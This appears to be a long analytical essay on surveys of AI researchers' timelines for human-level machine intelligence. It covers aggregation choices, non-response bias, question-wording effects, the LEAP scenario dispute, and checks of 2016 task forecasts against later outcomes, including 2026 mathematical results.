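The method of averaging matters more. An analyst can take the median of everyone's probabilities for a given year instead of the mean. Suppose a third person, Joan, joins Ruth and Karl and gives the same dates as Karl. The mean of the three curves reaches 50% after about 41 years. The median curve is the same as Karl's and reaches 50% after 60 years, so Ruth's answer has no effect on it. In real data, a minority with early dates raises the mean in the first decades, and a minority with very late dates lowers it later. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the forecast look more certain.

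The method of combining respondents' answers mostly affects the ends of the curve. Adamczewski found that his methods gave a median date for HLMI very close to the published one. Zhang and colleagues found the same with another median-based method, which takes the median of the respondents' shape and scale values. Their method gives 2058 instead of 2061 for the 2016 answers. The difference is larger for forecasts of the next ten years. Among the respondents asked for probabilities in 2023, the mean chance of HLMI within a decade was 18%, but the median was 10%.

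The better choice depends on how much one trusts people with extreme views. Making a very small probability ten times smaller barely changes the ordinary mean. Averaging 10% with 1% gives 5.5%, and averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2% and 1.0% for the same pairs. It fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can make the aggregate 0% or 100%. Adamczewski used the median, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

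His biggest change, which was more interpretive than statistical, was to treat the HLMI and FAOL questions as two wordings of a single question and give them equal weight. This put the combined median date at 2073, 26 years after the published date for HLMI. He combined them partly because readers were ignoring the FAOL result. Of 20 papers citing the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Anyone who thinks that "every task" and "every occupation" mean different things has no reason to combine the two results. But the result depends far more on the choice of question, which moves it by decades, than on the choice of curve, which barely moves it.

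### Whether there is a consensus

Charts of the ESPAI results show a narrow band around the aggregate curve. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shows how much the average might change if the organizers drew another sample of the same size, not how closely the experts agreed. It was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had replied, and Grace and colleagues say this does not mean that respondents' predictions were converging. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

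Individual answers varied widely. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI. Their median answer was 20 years, and about 70% of answers fell between seven years (2030) and 50 years (2073). The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 20 years, and the middle 70% of their answers ran from 4% to 75%. Everyone within each group answered the same question in the same format, so differences in wording can't explain either range.

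In 2016, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, but where they had taken their first degree did. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years and those who had studied in North America in 74, though both groups published at the same conferences. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019, and it persisted in 2023, when respondents from Asian universities expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined.

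Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. Of the 671 asked in the 2023 survey how far their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and only 10% a lot.

The researchers therefore don't agree on 2047 or any other date. They come closest to agreeing that HLMI is a real possibility by 2063. In 2023, about 85% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 40 years. A similar majority thought it less than certain, but estimates between those limits varied widely.

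### Who answers the survey

About 15% of the people the 2023 survey reached took part, which is normal for a survey of this kind. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts points to a larger survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, that had a response rate of 4%. But the results can still be skewed if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

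The organizers used public information, such as web pages and citation counts, to compare random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The survey therefore leans toward academics and less cited researchers. Zhang and colleagues found the same lean in 2019.

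Most of these traits had no clear connection with the dates people gave, but region did. Researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI earlier and were less likely to reply, so a fully representative survey would probably have put the date slightly before 2047. The effect of the shortage of people from industry is harder to judge. Those at the leading companies may know about systems the public hasn't seen, and industry staff may differ from academics in other ways that a comparison of job titles and citations would miss.

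Another worry is that people with a special interest in advanced AI are more likely to reply. The evidence is mostly reassuring. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, and few people left after seeing the questions: 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. In 2022 only 73% did, so the earlier survey was more vulnerable to this kind of bias.

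Respondents could still differ in opinion from non-respondents without differing in any visible trait. In 2024 the organizers provided a link where people who declined could explain why, but only 12 of the tens of thousands contacted did so. Two of the 12 said that one reason was to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. AI Impacts lists non-response among the survey's real weaknesses, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents give different answers.

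### Researchers as forecasters

Even a perfect sample would only show what AI researchers think. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that people with deep knowledge of a subject have often predicted it badly. The respondents may also know little about the money, politics and regulation that affect the pace of AI progress. Some struggled with the format. About 200 of the 2,752 who answered questions about dates gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because a milestone can't be less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one. The analysts discarded those answers.

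Researchers may still be worth listening to, partly because they know the technology and have watched it develop. In the paper on the first survey, Grace and colleagues added that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. If AI is similar, experts could use that regularity to forecast progress without knowing what the next discovery will be. Averaging forecasts also helps. When some people guess too early and others too late, their errors partly cancel, so the average can be much more accurate than a typical individual forecast.

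But averaging can't remove an error that most respondents share, however many respondents there are. The surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022 all gave a date of about 2060, but they weren't independent evidence, because the people surveyed came from the same two conferences and knew much the same things about AI. The date then moved by 13 years in one eventful year. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, but a shift that large suggests that the earlier date was poorly supported.

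Grace and colleagues give two reasons for caution about these forecasts. Individual dates are so far apart that most must be well off, however accurate the average is. The average can't be a reliable guide either, because small changes to the question change the date by a lot. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave dates put it 17 years away.

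## How question wording changes the answers

ESPAI randomly assigned each respondent one version of a question, which makes each pair of versions a controlled experiment. With hundreds of people in each group, differences between the people should mostly even out, so a large gap between the groups' answers must come from the questions.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half the respondents gave years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format), and the other half gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years format). For HLMI the set years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, according to the questionnaire published by AI Impacts (2022).

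In 2023, Grace and colleagues got different forecasts for HLMI depending on whether they asked for years or probabilities. The 875 people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while the 837 who gave probabilities put it at 2057. The format shouldn't matter, because someone who sees an even chance of HLMI within 20 years can answer "20 years" to one version and "50%" to the other.

The experiment shows that the format matters but not why. Curve-fitting is unlikely to explain the gap, because 34 years is within the 40 that the question covered, so the analysts did not need to extend the curves beyond the years they had asked about. A more likely explanation is that asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that such a year exists. Skeptics must then write "never" or pick a distant date, whereas in the other format they can enter a low probability three times. Respondents may also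 take the years offered as a hint about which dates are reasonable.

The effect also appeared in 2016, though its size is less certain. In a regression controlling for respondents' gender, citations, seniority and region, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities format lowered the logarithm of the time to HLMI by 0.34, making the wait about 29% shorter (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). The standard error was 0.17, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a halving. The halving seen in 2023 is only just inside that range, but it comes from comparing two averaged curves rather than individual answers, so the effect may not have grown.

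In 2016 the format affected the answers to every forecasting question, and in 2022 and 2023 the fixed-years format again gave systematically later dates. Neither paper names a task that broke the pattern, but they don't give the task dates separately for each format. Exceptions would be hard to detect anyway, because some tasks in the 2016 survey had only 24 respondents, or about 12 per format.

We don't know which format gives more accurate forecasts. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the research on forecasting, so they averaged the answers from both formats. That is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't correct the error if one format is much better than the other.

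The format also affects comparisons with other surveys. AI Impacts' *Predictions of human level AI timelines* lists about 20 surveys, most of which asked for years and so probably got earlier dates than ESPAI's mixture of formats would have. For a fairer comparison, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses only the 2016 respondents who gave years. Their median answer was 2057, compared with dates between 2035 and 2050 in earlier surveys. The format can't account for all of that difference, and the stricter definition of HLMI probably explains some of the rest.

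### Tasks and occupations

A much larger gap separates HLMI from the full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap was wider in both previous surveys. But if an occupation consists of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. FAOL could even come earlier, since some human tasks aren't part of any job.

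Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. One possibility is a pure framing effect, in which respondents have the same event in mind but give a later date when asked about "occupations" than when asked about "tasks". Another is that they have different events in mind. An early version of the paper, quoted in Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), suggests that people may picture physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They may also assume that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines, although the question tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Even Sarma and colleagues, who were reviewing the survey, make this mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

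The preceding questions may also have affected the answers. Respondents in the FAOL group first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group did not get these questions beforehand. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led the FAOL group to give a later date for automating all occupations.

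But the final FAOL question can't be the only source of the gap, because the answers about single jobs were already inconsistent. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109. Those educated in North America also put the automation of AI research later, about 50 years after HLMI. Machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at AI research, so these dates are in the wrong order.

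The last explanation is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who feared a war or a collapse of research funding therefore had a reason to give FAOL a later date. This probably explains little of the gap. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI by 2033 at 18% on average, and those who gave years were more optimistic. The forecast chance of FAOL didn't reach 10% until 2037. For disruption alone to lower the chance from 18% to 10%, respondents would have to expect at least a 44% chance of a disaster within 14 years that ruled out FAOL altogether. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but the average one probably isn't.

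Respondents were assigned at random, so the difference between the two sets of questions caused the gap. But the wording, the preceding questions and the assumption about science all changed together, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. A better experiment would vary the three independently, which takes eight versions of the survey. The 2,488 people who answered one question or the other in 2023 would have been enough for about 310 per version. To distinguish a framing effect from a difference in meaning, the organizers would also have to ask respondents what they thought the words meant, or put both questions to the same people and see whether they defended the difference between their answers.

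Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time, which allows a third estimate. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, but it only weakly favors the earlier date, because the typical area could reach human level decades before the hardest one.

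### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published by the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2025, gives the first results from LEAP, a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly. One question was about three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society.

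The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress, not how likely each scenario was.

Bouchard, a critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a predicted share of votes can't be read as a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. Similarly, one panelist might be 99% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose the slow scenario, and another only 51% sure, but both would answer 30%.

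The problem can be put in a formula. Let r be the chance a panelist gives to rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The share the panelist should expect is

s = ra + (1 − r)b

This equals r for every panelist only if the future panel always judges correctly and unanimously (a = 1 and b = 0). Otherwise, people with very different views can give the same answer, as in this invented example:

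| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Tom | 30% | 70% | 3% | 23.1% |

Tom thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Ines does, but both would answer about 23%. Few panelists are likely to have worked through this in the middle of a long survey. Some probably gave their own probability of each scenario instead, and at least one later said he had. The published average may therefore mix answers to two questions.

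Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, defended the design. He argued that nobody can objectively settle which scenario best describes 2030, but the institute can count panelists' votes, which lets it score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. He first said the results could still be presented as probabilities if the report added that they referred to the best-matching scenario. But by December 2 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The original reading had already spread. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the experts' odds, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gave both versions in the same blog post.

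Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no lower option to choose, and the scenarios might have raised their expectations. Murphy replied that "best matching" covered anything below the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the answers gave no sign that most respondents found the slow scenario far too ambitious. Bouchard answered that measuring how much wording affects the answers takes more than one version of a question, just as a drug trial needs a control group. She is right about this, since the ESPAI organizers could measure their 17-year format effect only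 because they had asked the question both ways.

For its spring 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute worded a question about AGI differently. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. This is a true probability, although it still concerns the panel's opinion and not AGI itself. They then gave a year, assuming this would happen. The median expert's answers were 80% and 2050, but 2050 isn't a median date in ESPAI's sense, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Including that chance moves the date to roughly 2057.

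### Comparing surveys from different years

Differences in wording alone could easily move a forecast date for HLMI by 13 years, the gap between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts. Switching from one answer format to the other would have moved the 2023 date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks would have moved it by 69. If two surveys differ in either respect, even a gap of decades between their dates is weak evidence that researchers changed their minds. Wording can also hide a real change in opinion, as the looser definition used by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 could have done.

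The move from 2060 to 2047 is better evidence because the organizers barely changed the survey. Both years had the same definition of HLMI, the same assumption about undisturbed science and the same even split between formats. Grace and colleagues even kept a mistake from an earlier survey, which had asked about HLMI in 40 years instead of the intended 50 used for other milestones, so that the answers would stay comparable. Any bias from the wording should be about equal in both years and largely cancel in the difference between the two dates.

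The shift also appears within each format. Among respondents who gave years, the average time to a 50% chance of HLMI, after trimming extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). Respondents who gave probabilities in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, even though their format normally produces later dates.

The FAOL date also moved earlier, by 48 years compared with 13 for HLMI. Both shifts cut the remaining wait by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL. The close match may be partly luck, since only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 26 years later while the HLMI date stayed the same. Still, separate groups answering very different questions both gave earlier dates in 2023, which is hard to explain by the wording of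 either question.

Respondents can interpret the same wording differently at different times. By the fall of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, "unaided machines" may have made them think of chatbots and office work instead of the robots they had pictured a year earlier. Some of the 13 years could reflect this change in interpretation, and the survey results can't be used to separate it from a change in how fast respondents expected AI to advance.

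## Survey forecasts checked against what happened

The narrower forecasts in the 2016 ESPAI are old enough to check, though nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and collected 24 to 52 estimates per task.

### Levermore's score for the 2016 survey

In February 2023, Levermore checked the answers of the respondents who had given years. The others had given probabilities for fixed dates at least ten years ahead, none of which had arrived. The survey was about six and a half years old, but he compared what AI had publicly done with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, to allow labs a year to demonstrate a task once it became feasible.

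To estimate how many tasks the forecasts implied, he sorted them into bands and added up a typical probability for each band:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9

He judged that AI had achieved 10, so the total was almost exactly right.

The Brier score requires one probability per task, but each respondent had given three dates, for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Levermore used the probability attached to the latest date that had passed. For phone banking, the median answers were 10% after three years and 50% after six. He scored this as a 10% forecast, although a straight line between the two points gives 43% at his cutoff. If the 10% date had not yet passed, he rounded the forecast up to 10%. Overall, 24 tasks counted as 10% forecasts, seven as 50% and one (poker) as 90%.

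His first score was 0.19. Two days later he corrected it to 0.21 because he had changed his mind about two tasks. He now counted beating the best StarCraft players as unmet and explaining a machine's moves in a computer game as met. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, since a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The whole correction came from the other judgment, which is debatable. It replaced a penalty of 0.01 with one of 0.81, adding 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

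Another close call was the task of writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. One teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less, and another gave one 5 out of 9, which is a solid pass but not a high grade. Levermore ruled the task unmet, though he later thought that GPT-4, released that March, met the standard. Counting the task as met would raise the corrected score to 0.24.

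He also tested whether the researchers' forecasts were consistently too early or too late. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Both are worse than their actual score of 0.21, so he concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate and that the overall pace they forecast was about right.

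That conclusion holds for the pace, but the researchers' opinions about which tasks would come first barely improved their score. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The rounding rule doesn't explain this, because reading each probability off a straight line also gives about 0.22.

Levermore was more positive about their ability to tell tasks apart, because randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave a much worse score of 0.31. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Shuffling is also an easy test to beat, because it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, whereas the flat 28% forecast is never confident.

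### Errors that cancelled out

The total was right because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. The table groups the 32 tasks by kind and compares the number expected by the cutoff, linearly interpolated between the stated dates, with the number Levermore judged achieved.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech and code | 14 | 3.5 | 7 |
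| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Music and physics | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |

AI achieved twice as many language and coding tasks as the researchers expected, but less than a third as many game tasks. The exact numbers don't mean much, because each group had so few tasks and the rulings on them are so debatable. But Levermore saw the same pattern, and wasn't sure it would last. The mathematics forecasts show why he was right to be cautious. The researchers gave the two mathematics tasks almost no chance of being achieved by 2022, and neither was, so in 2023 those forecasts looked perfect.

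### Alexander's review

In June 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the same 2016 forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He agreed with Levermore that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and added history essays as another. By his count, the researchers' forecasts were too late for six tasks and too early for another six. AI still couldn't beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, the only outcome that contradicted a forecast the researchers had been 90% sure of. Alexander called the accuracy "mind-boggling", and was especially struck that the median date for history essays was 2023, the year he thought AI managed them.

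That exact match depends on the answer format. Alexander, like Levermore, used the medians of the people who had given years. Grace and colleagues combined both formats and published a forecast of 2026 for the same task, an error of three years, which is still respectable over a decade.

Alexander's bigger doubts came from the 2022 survey, which repeated the 2016 questions word for word. He counted nine of the tasks as achieved by June 2023, all sooner than the 2022 respondents' median dates. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. He left out transcribing speech and making a video of a scene from a new angle, although he had counted both as achieved when he scored the 2016 survey. Including them would have made the 2022 survey look even worse.

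AI already seemed able to do some of the nine tasks when the 2022 survey asked about them. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They expected it to write simple Python programs and do a kind of image sorting in 2025, although Alexander judged that AI had managed both by 2021. The organizers kept these tasks so that the surveys would ask about the same ones. Grace and colleagues did the same in 2023, including every 2016 task whether or not they thought AI had already done it.

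Respondents may have assumed that any task on the list was still unsolved, and so read the question more strictly. Alexander tried to rule this out by looking at five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Nobody had achieved these when the respondents answered, so he thought the right answer was "three months". The median answers were between four and ten years.

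This is a good test of whether researchers saw ChatGPT coming, but it doesn't fully rule out the trick-question explanation. A task counts as feasible up to a year before a lab achieves it, so these five were already feasible in the summer of 2022 and the right answer was "now", just as it was for poker. Unlike with poker, though, there was no public demonstration for respondents to overlook. Their error on these five is therefore harder to explain as a strict reading of the question, and more likely to be a misjudgment of what the labs could do.

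Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by choosing a delay that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. He thinks they give about three years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for a middling one and 50 for a hard one. People who answer this way would give the same delays in any year, so their predicted dates would move later as time passed. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if the delays had stayed the same. If he is right, the 2016 researchers did well partly by luck, because many middling tasks were about six years away.

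But the forecasts for three tasks became much earlier. The date for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027, and the date for writing a bestselling book from 2046 to 2032. Alexander treated these three as outliers that distorted the average. For mathematics, at least, the 2022 respondents were much closer to the truth than those of 2016.

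He judged that the forecasts contain some information, though not much. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. They had expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so.

### The ten-year forecasts in 2026

The 2016 respondents' ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. Combining both formats, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave each of 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by then. The table covers three tasks from each of four groups (language, code and mathematics, games, and physical work), including at least one per group that AI had not achieved by June 2023. Truck driving comes from a separate set of questions about occupations. Grace and colleagues charted the 2023 dates without listing the numbers, so the 2023 column gives ranges inferred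 from their text and the order of the chart.

| Task | 2016 median | 2023 median | Achieved | Source for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | By 2028 | Not by June 2023, probably since | Alexander |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | By 2028 | 2023 | Alexander |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | By 2033 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander |
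| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | By 2028 | 2021 | Alexander |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | By 2033 | November 2025 | DeepSeek |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2034–2047 | Arguably 2026 | Todd |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | By 2028 | 2019 | Alexander |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | By 2028 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | By 2033 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander |
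| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | By 2033 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | By 2033 | Arguably April 2026 | Race organizers |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | After 2033 | Only on a few routes | Aurora |

The Go question in the 2016 survey was about whether a program could beat Lee Sedol after about 50,000 practice games, roughly as many as Lee had played in his life. AlphaGo had already beaten him two months before the survey opened, but Grace and colleagues noted that it had probably played 100 million games. The surveyed researchers were right to expect a win with so little practice to come much later than a win without that limit, and the date they forecast hasn't arrived.

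The largest errors in the table are in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. This was about 24 years before the 2016 median date, but only two years before the 2022 median date. The theorem-proving task is harder to judge, because the question required the machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, which is surely enough to count as routine, but people had already posed these problems.

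AI reached the essay-writing and Python milestones three years earlier than forecast. The translation milestone has no clear date because the standard, matching a fluent amateur on most kinds of text in most popular languages, is vague. The best models have probably met it since 2023, so the 2016 survey's forecast of 2024 may be close.

AI progress in games fell behind the forecasts, although the record probably exaggerates how far. DeepMind's program AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active StarCraft II players in 2019 but did not beat the very best, and DeepMind then moved on to other work. The survey asked what a top lab could do if it chose to, and labs may have stopped trying. Winning at Angry Birds wouldn't make a company much money, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that AI can't do it.

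This excuse doesn't work for laundry, because a robot that could fold it quickly would be worth a great deal. The 2016 respondents gave laundry folding a median date of 2022, and those who gave years were 90% sure of it by 2026. By 2025, robots from several companies could fold clothes in demonstrations, but more slowly than a practiced employee. The 2016 respondents gave 2027 as the date for truck driving, and the 2023 respondents put it well after that. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but that is a small part of what truck drivers do.

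Running is the exception in robotics. In April 2026 the organizers of a half marathon for robots in Beijing gave the winning time as 50 minutes and 26 seconds, for a humanoid built by the phone maker Honor. That beat the human world record by several minutes and averages just under 12 minutes for each 5 km, faster than anyone has run that distance. The robot didn't race the fastest humans, so a strict judge might not count it. If it counts, it came about two years before the 2016 median date. A bipedal runner needs speed and balance on a known course, whereas folding laundry requires handling soft objects that lie differently each time. The robotics forecasts that proved too early were mainly about handling objects, the skill that Michie had warned people take for granted.

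The forecast total may again have been about right. The medians of the respondents who gave years imply about 19 achieved tasks by mid-2026. Alexander had counted 11 by June 2023, and the Putnam competition, the robot race and translation would bring that to 14. Phone banking, reading text aloud like a voice actor, recognizing an object from a single picture and imitating a particular singer are plausible additions that would make it 18, though each of these additions is open to dispute.

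The researchers' most confident forecasts did badly. Those who gave their forecasts as years gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being achieved by 2026, so they should have been wrong about roughly one. AI had achieved four of the nine by June 2023. The other five were phone banking, laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Even if phone banking now counts as achieved, the other four, three of which are games, apparently don't. The researchers were overconfident about these tasks, unless the labs could have done them but didn't try.

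### The Millennium Prize problems

The 2023 survey included a new question about when an AI system, given a list of famous mathematical problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". The median date, about 2050, was slightly later than the one for HLMI. The two dates are consistent, because machines could do everything better than people and still fail at a problem that no person can solve.

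The late-2024 survey put the date at about 2054. Researchers had already shortened their forecasts for contest mathematics by decades, but they still thought of research as a different kind of work.

Forecasters outside the survey expected a solution sooner, though most of them were predicting an easier achievement. The median expert in the first LEAP surveys, published by Murphy and colleagues in November 2025, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one by 2040. Victoria Bazir reports that the median was 20% for 2030. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

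In their written reasons, panelists with high forecasts often cited the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad that July. Those with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from producing anything serious on these problems. Todd, also a panelist, expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries, and gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted such rapid progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

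The public forecasting site Metaculus had two relevant questions. On the first, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), forecasters gave AI a 38% chance in November 2025. The second, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), required the system to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median date was December 2033 in January 2025. By mid-2026 the median had moved to December 2035, and the chance of a solution before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 27%. Only 17 people had forecast by then, so these figures may reflect the opinions of a few users who rarely returned to the question. Still, the forecasts became more pessimistic in the last year and a half before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

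On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The company started with about 100 agents and increased to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours. They proved that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time, which settles the Navier–Stokes problem in the negative. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI announced the result on September 8.

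This is very close to what the ESPAI question described, down to the list of problems. Only the absence of human input is open to argument, because OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, also raised the possibility that the model had learned from his unpublished work. He and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before it was made public, but that the company couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models.

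Even if someone decides that the agents had too much help, the late-2024 median date still looks very wrong. For that date to be right, AI would have to remain unable for another 28 years to do alone what it did in 2026 with some direction.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, so AI had helped to solve two of the six remaining problems in under eleven weeks. He guided Claude for part of the work, so the proof is a weaker example of AI working alone than Navier–Stokes, but the LEAP question required only substantial assistance. The median forecast of 60% by 2040 has a Brier score of 0.16, and the forecast of 20% by 2030 has a score of 0.64. The experts correctly thought that this was more likely than not to happen by 2040, but they expected it to take much longer than ten months from when they published their forecast.

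The Metaculus question about an independent system is stricter, because neither proof can count until a journal has reviewed and published it. Todd thinks formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. The Riemann proof may be even slower to reach a journal. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four computer checks on the proof's 175,187 files, and all four finished without errors. But the explanation he is writing for human readers had reached 265 pages within two days of the announcement and still relied on the computer proof for the central inequality.

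## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

The ESPAI organizers offered their 2023 respondents $50 each, regardless of how accurate their forecasts turn out to be, and respondents answered alone. A forecasting tournament scores people on questions with fixed resolution criteria and rewards the best forecasts. Some tournaments also have forecasters write out their reasons and debate them. A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its forecasts mostly reflects people changing their minds rather than a new set of respondents.

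### Superforecasters

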